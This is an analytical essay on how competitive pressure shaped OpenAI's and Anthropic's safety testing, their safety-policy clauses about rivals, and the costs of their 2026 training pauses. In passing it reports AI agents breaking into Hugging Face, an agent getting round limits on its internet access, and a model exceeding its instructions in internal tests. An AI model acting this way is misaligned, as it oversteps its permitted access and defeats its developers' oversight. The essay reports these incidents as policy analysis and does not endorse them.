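OpenAI seems to have tested more thoroughly in 2026. It says GPT-5.6 went through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", although this may refer to the amount of work rather than the number of weeks. For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation required before any internal use. It had also paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as described in a later section.

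OpenAI tested more than before even though it still had a close rival. In its announcement of GPT-5.6, it put the model's best version within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely used index. This casts some doubt on the idea that rivals had prevented more testing earlier, but the newer models were also more dangerous, which gave OpenAI a stronger reason to test. The company also had more computing power, and offering GPT-5.6 as a preview first made the wait for the full release less of a disadvantage.

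### What the lawsuits add

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over the emails and minutes that show why it chose a release date. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's release to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, Tech Policy Press reported.

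In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers give a second possible reason, accusing investors of pressing OpenAI to launch sooner "to meet financial and/or competitive objectives". That wording leaves open whether the investors were worried about Google or wanted their money sooner. The lawyers did not yet know who these investors were, and they made the allegation on "information and belief", which means their clients believe it but have no first-hand knowledge of it.

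Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, said he expected to show a jury that the safety team had objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had quit over it, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI announced Sutskever's resignation the day after the launch, but the timing is poor evidence that GPT-4o was his reason for leaving. He had been absent from the company since late 2023, when Altman returned as chief executive after being removed in a vote that Sutskever had at first supported.

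Later complaints can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed "months of safety testing into a single week" because of competition. It supports this with the remark about the launch party, which one anonymous person made to the Washington Post two years earlier, so it does not add a second witness. It also cites Sutskever's description of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" and Murati's complaint that he told different people opposite things. If Sutskever and Murati are right, outsiders should be slower to accept Altman's explanations, but neither remark explains why he chose 13 May.

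Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024 over what he called the betrayal of its non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, with Altman and Sutskever among the witnesses, and Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

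Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo, an update of GPT-4, without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one. According to the Piedmont Exedra, an expert witness on non-profit organisations said that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts. Even if Molo is right, the reason Altman supposedly gave was that the rules didn't require a review, which is closer to OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 than to a claim about rivals.

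For GPT-4o, the most useful documents would be the launch plans from before April 2024 and any notes from the meeting that produced the fallback plan. If OpenAI had planned to launch in June and moved the date when it learned of Google's event, Google was at least part of the reason. Showing that Google was also a binding constraint would require evidence that OpenAI would have used the extra weeks for testing. A June plan that also allowed only one week for the evaluations would suggest otherwise.

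## OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Outsiders may have to wait for a trial to learn why OpenAI released GPT-4o when it did. Written safety policies are easier to examine, and some companies use them to state in advance how a rival's behaviour could change their own precautions. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. Anthropic went further in February 2026, replacing a promise to pause with several such clauses. A written clause can still be a pretext, but the company has to give its reason before it needs one, and outsiders can compare that reason with what the company does later.

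### OpenAI's four conditions

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding which abilities make a model dangerous and what safeguards to require. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

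Suppose a rival releases a model that can help an amateur make a known biological weapon, with no filter to block such requests. OpenAI has an equally capable model with a filter that blocks 95 per cent of them. The filter also blocks some requests from legitimate biologists, who start moving to the rival, and OpenAI would like to relax it.

To confirm the change in risk, OpenAI would have to check that the rival's model is as capable as it seems and really lacks safeguards. This standard is stricter than the one American law sets for a seller matching a rival's price, who needs only a reasonable belief that the rival offered that price.

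Whether relaxing the filter would raise the overall risk depends on the kind of danger. An attacker needs only one unfiltered model, so OpenAI's filter protects fewer people once the rival's model is available. It still protects some, because an amateur attacker who already uses ChatGPT may never look for an alternative. The argument for relaxing safeguards fails completely if the danger is that OpenAI's model will break into other systems by itself, because weaker controls would add a second danger to the one from the rival's badly controlled model.

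The requirement to stay more protective than the rival restrains OpenAI least when the rival is most reckless. The rival in the example blocks nothing, so OpenAI could cut the share its filter blocks from 95 per cent to 10 and still comply. Only the judgment about overall risk could then prevent the cut. The requirement would, however, stop two companies with the same clause from driving each other's safeguards down to nothing, because the less careful one could not cite the other as a reason to weaken its own.

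OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. Outsiders can easily observe only the announcement, and OpenAI does not appear to have made one. If OpenAI has kept to the clause, it has not yet lowered any safeguard the clause covers in response to competition.

The clause could become easier to use as weaker developers catch up, which Amodei estimates rarely takes Chinese companies more than a year. A follower that publishes its model's weights cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. If OpenAI relaxed its own safeguards whenever a follower did this, its protection against a given danger would last about as long as its lead over the least careful follower. That might be reasonable once anyone could download a model with the dangerous ability, but OpenAI would be relaxing its safeguards because of a company that was never close to overtaking it.

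### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and withdrew in 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The original policy defined AI Safety Levels, each pairing a level of capability with the safeguards it required. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

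From October 2024, a footnote to the promise allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a clause much like this one in April 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the promise with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

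The difference is greatest for models that can dramatically speed up AI research itself. Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use such a model, or steal its weights, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic could do all the planned work, fail to achieve what it recommends and carry on training without breaking its policy.

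Anthropic kept its existing protections for models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, and it expects to meet the standard it recommends to others for these models. The withdrawn promise therefore matters mainly for more capable models, for which adequate safeguards may be expensive or not yet exist.

Anthropic (2026) said the change was meant to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, most of the mainstream press described the change as abandoning a core safety promise. He thinks that description is oversimplified but not wrong.

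### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

Anthropic justifies the new policy as a response to a collective action problem, in which the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic made its promises conditional because it concluded that keeping an absolute promise could leave the world less safe.

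Suppose three developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14.3 per cent. If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, it falls to 9.8 per cent. The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises each of the others' risk above 7.4 per cent, for example because they no longer have a careful competitor to learn from.

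The argument works better for a developer that is already careful. If the developer that pauses has only a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk starts at about 10.7 per cent and the pause removes less than one percentage point. An increase from 5 to 5.5 per cent in the risk from each of the others is then enough to cancel the benefit. Anthropic presumably sees itself as this kind of developer. But its old promise required a pause only when it could not keep the risk from its own models acceptable, and in that situation its chance of causing a catastrophe would not be so low.

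Formal models do not settle how rivals would react if one company slowed down. In Gan's model of three racing companies, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three would, but it still helps. However, Gan assumes the companies are equally careful, so his model leaves out the loss Anthropic fears most, that a careful company would give up its place to a careless one.

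Amodei himself gives a reason to value safety promises that a company makes without its rivals. In the "race to the top" he describes, a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits and customers, and its competitors copy the practice to win them back. He says this effect is strong and that people underestimate it. Anthropic's 2023 policy seems to be an example, since thezvi credits it with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. If competitors copy a strict promise, withdrawing it does harm beyond the extra risk from Anthropic's models. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Rivals would presumably continue in that case too, so he evidently thinks that stopping alone would be right in at least one case.

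Even if every step of Anthropic's argument is right, it does not show that the company had to drop its old promise. Anthropic could have kept the promise and suspended it when a careless competitor was actually about to overtake it, as the 2024 footnote already allowed.

### A situation that "has not yet arisen"

Anthropic fears that a careless rival could force it to choose between pausing and keeping its position. It says in version 3.0 of its safety policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, Anthropic expected competition to constrain it but was not yet constrained in February 2026.

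Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that with AI advancing so rapidly, unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The policy describes rivals that train and release models without strong safeguards, while Kaplan's remark is about their speed. Both statements can be true, because a competitor can be fast without being careless, but they lead to different promises. If Anthropic were worried only about careless rivals, it could promise to pause whenever its close competitors were adequately careful. But if it is worried about losing its place to anyone fast, it has a reason to keep going even when competitors are careful. The policy is the better guide to Anthropic's commitments, which now include a promise to delay when competitors are careful. Kaplan's remark may better reflect what persuaded the company's leaders, though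 a short comment to a reporter is weak evidence of that.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still says that the situation has not arisen. The break-ins that OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed over the next two months strengthen the case that some competitors' safeguards are weak. However, Anthropic had to make the same disclosure about its own models, so these incidents do not show that it was more careful than its competitors.

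### What Anthropic promises to do about competitors

Anthropic's conditional promises are in Appendix A of the policy. The two that can require a delay apply only to a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant |
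| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

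Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and cannot show that it is safe. If it has clear evidence that every competitor is a year behind, it must wait. If it thinks they are probably a year behind but one might be only three months behind, the evidence isn't clear and it has promised nothing. It has also promised nothing if four competitors are close and three of them can show that their models are safe, but the fourth reveals too little for anyone to tell whether its model is.

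Anthropic's argument for the policy applies only when a competitor is both close and careless. But the gap between the promises also includes every case in which Anthropic does not know how close or how careful its competitors are. Such cases are probably common, since developers guard their progress. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

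Anthropic also needs less evidence to end a delay than to start one. Its promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but it may resume as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant. A single worrying report about a rival might be enough to end the delay.

Anthropic could have chosen the opposite rule and promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a careless competitor was about to overtake it. Under that rule it may wait while a careless rival passes, whereas under its actual rule it may press on with a dangerous model to stay ahead of a rival that was never close. Which mistake is worse depends on how much safer the world is with Anthropic in front, and Anthropic is not an impartial judge of that. The missile gap is a reason for caution about pressing on, since even sincere analysts greatly overestimated Soviet progress.

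The policy also lets Anthropic make a case for continuing even if it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. It may argue that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. It must then report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

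Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve the report on their own. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also explicitly approve the report. This helps guard against pretexts because it puts the competitive claim on record when the company makes the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant risks from its own models even if it thinks their marginal effect is small.

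### Later versions of the policy

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective on 2 April, added a note to Appendix A that nothing there prevents Anthropic from pausing in other circumstances. In wording that version 3.4 retains, Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where none of the listed situations applies. Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 mostly clarifications. That is a fair description of the note, since Anthropic had always been free to pause and the note does not specify when it would.

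Version 3.2, at the end of April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the danger of new biological and chemical weapons. The definition had covered models that could significantly help a capable team create such weapons. It now covers models that can stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

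The definition of a highly capable model has changed more than once. Since version 3.1, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. A doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the resources and methods behind a model normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold.

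Until July, Anthropic compared progress with the rate it would expect if AI did not contribute significantly to the research. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest such rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas previously this only had to be possible. The threshold would not be met if AI did most of the research but only kept progress steady while other sources of improvement ran out.

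Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found that point hard to define. This explanation is plausible, but the revision also makes the threshold harder to reach. The promises to delay apply only above the threshold, so they are now less likely to apply.

### What happened when Anthropic reached the threshold

The revised threshold became relevant within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Evaluators at METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already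 crossed the threshold.

Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Ajeya Cotra of METR later said that it looked to her as though they had (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Anthropic also said it was still evaluating what the determination implied.

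Appendix A probably did not require Anthropic to stop. The promise for a company in the lead covers models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, and the filing gives no expected date for them. Even if those models count, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, and Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise for when competitors are careful requires strong evidence that every close competitor can contain the risk. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have had that evidence after the summer's break-ins.

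In the same month, Anthropic nevertheless announced a training delay of at least six weeks, which a later section discusses. The delay probably fell outside the promises in Appendix A. If so, the note added in April describes it better than they do, and Anthropic was more cautious than it had promised to be. Its competitors and the public still cannot rely on it to do so again.

### The case for flexibility and the case for keeping promises

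Holden Karnofsky argued for the new policy inside Anthropic, where he works. According to thezvi's summary, Karnofsky thinks the original strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and ambitious goals are better. He joined Anthropic after it made the commitments, so he was not trying to escape a promise of his own.

A promise to stop might work badly, because a company that must halt when it crosses a line has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't crossed it, especially if the line is as hard to define as automated research. The dispute between METR and Anthropic over a factor of 1.97 illustrates how much can depend on a number near a threshold. A company may be more honest about the danger if it can acknowledge it without having to stop. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November on the basis of forecasts, when doing so did not oblige it to halt. This is some evidence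 for that view, though it does not show what Anthropic would have declared under the old rules.

Defenders can also point to the frameworks' influence on legislation, which no longer depends on Anthropic's promise. GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for California's and New York's AI laws and for the European Union's AI Act. In place of a promise it might not have kept, Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and it grades itself against those goals. It says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot reach them.

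thezvi gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise. He still thinks it broke promises on which people had relied, and that this makes future trust harder, both between AI companies and between them and governments. Trust is what competitors need to slow down together, as the models of pacing predict, so a company worried about a race has a particular reason to protect its reputation for keeping its word.

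How far Anthropic was bound depends partly on what people reasonably understood at the time. The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic always reserved the right to change it, but outsiders had grounds for treating the pause as a real commitment. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, which defended such policies as a practical way to get developers to pause. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic or argued against stricter laws because of such statements has a fair complaint, even if the new policy is wiser.

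In a second post, subtitled *Dive Into The Details*, thezvi reads version 3.0 as a plan rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic can change it at any time, and many of its requirements depend on whether Anthropic finds an argument strong enough, so readers mostly have to trust the company. He would expect Anthropic to meet the standards it recommends to the industry, at least while it is ahead. If it doesn't, he agrees with the forecaster Peter Wildeford that its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

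Anthropic's promise in Appendix A to apply those standards when it has a significant lead partly answers this criticism, but the promise depends on Anthropic's willingness to recognise that lead. Some critics went further and expected the company to do nothing that would much interfere with its business. The six-week delay is evidence against that prediction, though how strong depends on how much the delay affected the business.

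### How the clauses do on the six tests

Google DeepMind and Meta have used similar reasoning less explicitly. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it listed no conditions like OpenAI's four. In its own framework that month, Meta reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only matched what a rival had already released might not meet that test, so a rival's release could lower Meta's requirements without an announcement from Meta.

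OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses are easier to test. OpenAI's has the stricter evidence requirement, because its safeguards stay in place until it has confirmed what the rival did. Under Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, uncertainty about rivals counts in favour of proceeding, although Anthropic must describe its competitors in detail if it relies on the marginal risk argument. Neither company named a competitor when it adopted its clause, which is understandable for a rule about the future.

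The two clauses differ on size because they cover different kinds of measure. OpenAI's covers the strength of safeguards, and a stronger filter may drive away customers without causing any delay. Anthropic's covers delay and limits it, because Anthropic never promises to wait so long that it loses a significant lead. But the clause doesn't define how long a significant lead is. If it is three months, a company two months ahead could refuse a two-week delay, even though that would use up only a quarter of its lead.

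Appendix A does well on the removal test, which is about what a company does when competitive pressure eases. Anthropic has said that it will hold back if it is clearly ahead, so it would be easy to criticise if it used such a lead to go faster. OpenAI's clause contains no comparable promise. OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival, so it would have to strengthen its safeguards again if the rival's safeguards caught up. However, the four conditions do not cover what happens if the rival withdraws its model.

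Anthropic says in its policy that outside bodies should govern all the relevant developers and countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI's clause contains no such request, but this is weak evidence of OpenAI's position, since a company can support a law without mentioning it in its safety policy. Each company's response to actual bills, covered in a later section, is better evidence.

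Anthropic's record on consistency is mixed. Its leaders have given different accounts of the competitive pressure, and it recommends standards that it won't promise to meet. But it also delayed training when its policy probably did not require it to. OpenAI has apparently never used its clause about rivals, so there is little conduct to compare with the clause.

Both companies promise some disclosure. OpenAI has to announce an adjustment, but it would first decide for itself whether the adjustment was justified. Anthropic allows outside reviewers to read its risk reports without most of the redactions, and since a July revision it has had to disclose each redaction in the public version. The same revision guarantees the full report to fewer employees. Version 3.0 promised it to all staff with regular clearance, whereas version 3.4 promises it to at least 200 people, and the rest see a lightly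 redacted copy.

Competition also limits what the public can learn about the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic removed information that could speed up other AI developers, and that METR could not publish the forecasts for future models as a result. The reason may well be sound, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help anyone trying to do the same. But Anthropic declared the threshold met based on forecasts, so the public cannot check that decision without the kind of information Anthropic withheld. METR could see more than the public, and it had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on material it could not publish.

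## What the delays of 2026 cost OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their clauses about rivals, they assumed that a company that slows down while others carry on will lose its position. Both companies slowed down several times in 2026, so we can look for what they lost. A company is likely to lose some sales or part of its lead from any delay, but if no company can slow down alone, the loss should be too large to accept.

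| Company and dates | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of its model Mythos | Access for about 50 partners, from April | Mythos could find and exploit flaws in widely used software |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Sales of existing models; release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
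| OpenAI, from late September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Sales of existing models | An agent had got round limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Small-scale research; release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Better protection of model weights and better alignment |
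| Anthropic, 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | Using the model to make later ones more capable | Using it for safety and security research | More time for people to examine the model |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results. OpenAI gives the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Press Trust of India describes the agent's escape in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

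### Four months without a public Mythos

In October, Amodei explained what Anthropic had lost by delaying Mythos, after Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, accused the company of wanting only to reach superintelligence first. Calvin listed nine of Anthropic's actions, including huge contracts for computing power and quiet changes to its safety promises. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Amodei answered with nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was to turn away firms under Chinese control. Amodei wrote that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The blog Tech Trenches quotes this remark in a hostile post about the company's calls for caution.

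The length of the delay depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic had trained the model by February. The Russian article *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) gives February as the planned release date. If February was only the end of training, Anthropic would have spent some of the next four months on ordinary testing anyway. If that testing took six weeks, the extra delay would be about eleven weeks rather than seventeen. Outsiders could observe only about the last two months of the delay, because Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April.

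Anthropic may also have had other reasons to wait. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, which relays a Bloomberg article, notes that Mythos was large and expensive to run when Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was a cover story for this shortage. If Anthropic lacked the chips to sell Mythos widely, it lost fewer sales by waiting than the four-month delay suggests. Keeping the model private also made distillation harder, since competitors cannot train on answers they never see. Amodei has said that he does not consider distillation a serious commercial threat and worries more that a copy would have the dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

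His estimate of the lost lead is plausible but hard to confirm. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic's models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, and the writer Ramez Naam calculated that Mythos put Anthropic narrowly ahead. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the calculation meant much. A narrow lead on this index does not sound like a lead of several months, though Anthropic could have been further ahead in hacking than in other abilities.

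If so, that lead did not last. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking abilities, in April. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which thezvi describes in *AI #172* as the public's first access to a Mythos-class model. Within weeks, OpenAI announced a model that came within one point of Fable 5 on another index. Anthropic therefore had little time to sell Fable 5 without a close competitor, whereas it might have had at least two months if it had released Mythos in February.

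The cost is harder to find in Anthropic's revenue. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the prospectus for its share sale. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives quarterly growth of 145 per cent in the second quarter and 45 per cent in the third. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, which add up to the $16.3 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* takes from the prospectus for the first half.

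Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the spring, when the public could not use Mythos for most of the quarter, and by $5.2 billion in the next quarter, when customers could buy Fable 5. Spring revenue might have risen even faster with Mythos on sale. But it more than doubled in three months while Anthropic kept its best model off the market, so the company could clearly afford any sales it lost by waiting.

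Delaying a release also differs from slowing research. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos before the public could, and thezvi expected any effect of this on the company's progress to appear within a few months. This is the kind of hidden lead that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The Mythos delay is therefore good evidence that a leading company can give up sales for safety, but not that it can let its research fall behind.

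### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August pause interrupted training. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and moved the engineers to securing its systems. This is one of the few figures from either company for how much work it gave up. But Brockman did not say how long the sprint lasted, so the figure cannot be converted into weeks of lost progress.

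The pause had no obvious effect on OpenAI's standing that quarter. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI and others, and attributes its slower growth partly to how impressive Astra was. Users had also disliked three versions of Anthropic's Opus model, Fable had problems with data retention, and some observers attributed the slower growth to the season. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI had cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July and that Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent in September, so the companies' revenues reflect a price war as well as the quality of their models.

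The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days before OpenAI's decision became public. By late October thezvi considered it clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI released version 6.2 of its models. An October release of GPT-6.1 Astra might have changed that. But a model that exceeds its instructions in tests may also do so in a customer's systems, and OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. It had to weigh lost sales against the risk of another scandal, which could have cost it more than waiting.

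Google had the best opportunity to benefit from these pauses, but it did not release a new leading model to everyone either. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). About a month later the model was still in an evaluation period. thezvi thought it was almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5, because otherwise people would have heard about it "very loudly". This was a guess about a model few people had used, but there was no sign by then that Google had overtaken either company during the pauses.

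Altman says slower internal development has done real harm to OpenAI's competitive position, according to Free Press Journal, which cites the South China Morning Post. The report gives no figure. He had already accepted in September that safety measures would slow the company. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He added that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before giving the public more assurance. For example, he said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a documented argument that a project is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

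These remarks make it hard for OpenAI to blame a rival for inadequate safety later, but they commit it to little because OpenAI decides what counts as reckless. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that companies should also limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches points out that their proposal has no numerical threshold, no timetable and nobody to enforce it. Without these, outsiders can't work out how much the limit would slow OpenAI down.

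### Anthropic's delay until January

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the better test of whether a company can slow down alone, because it affects the next model and, according to Amodei, did not follow an incident. He announced it on 30 November in his second essay on pacing. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if necessary.

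According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is transferring more than 100 others. A hundred people are about 2 per cent of the 5,300 people it employed in September, but a larger share of its technical staff. If the transferred employees stay in their new jobs, Anthropic will lose more research to the transfers than to a six-week delay that ends in January.

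Evaluators from METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, six weeks would bring as much progress as eight to eighteen weeks did the year before. Anthropic will not lose all of that progress, because its smaller experiments continue and it can keep improving its existing models.

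Any lost sales will come later, when the new model reaches customers later than it would have without the delay. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. If that share applied to third-quarter sales, new models would bring in about $6 billion in six weeks. Most customers would presumably use an older Anthropic model in the meantime, so the loss should be smaller unless many leave for good. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised another $81 billion in November. It can afford to lose $6 billion, even though it has promised to spend hundreds of billions on computing power.

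The loss from Anthropic's 14-day wait is much smaller. If a new model would make the company's research 10 per cent faster than the previous one, going without it for 14 days would lose about 1.4 days of progress. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and he wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. At the same 10 per cent, a 90-day wait would lose 9 days. Anthropic's willingness to accept a longer wait under a common rule than it adopts alone is consistent with a real competitive constraint, but a loss of 1.4 days is too small to show how long it could afford to wait alone.

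Anthropic's prospectus fits poorly with the idea that the company can pace itself. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic still thinks that most pacing must involve the whole industry, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Yet by then Anthropic had already chosen to delay pretraining without a common rule. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic can delay alone for six weeks, but not for six months, without falling too far behind. Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers imply something similar, but Anthropic has not said how long it could delay.

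### Why the losses are hard to measure

At the start of December, nobody could know what Anthropic would lose from its training delay, because training was not yet due to start under the new schedule. The companies' 2026 sales figures come from models they trained before their pauses. A training delay in August could leave a company with a weaker model the following spring, and people might then blame its researchers or its prices instead of the delay.

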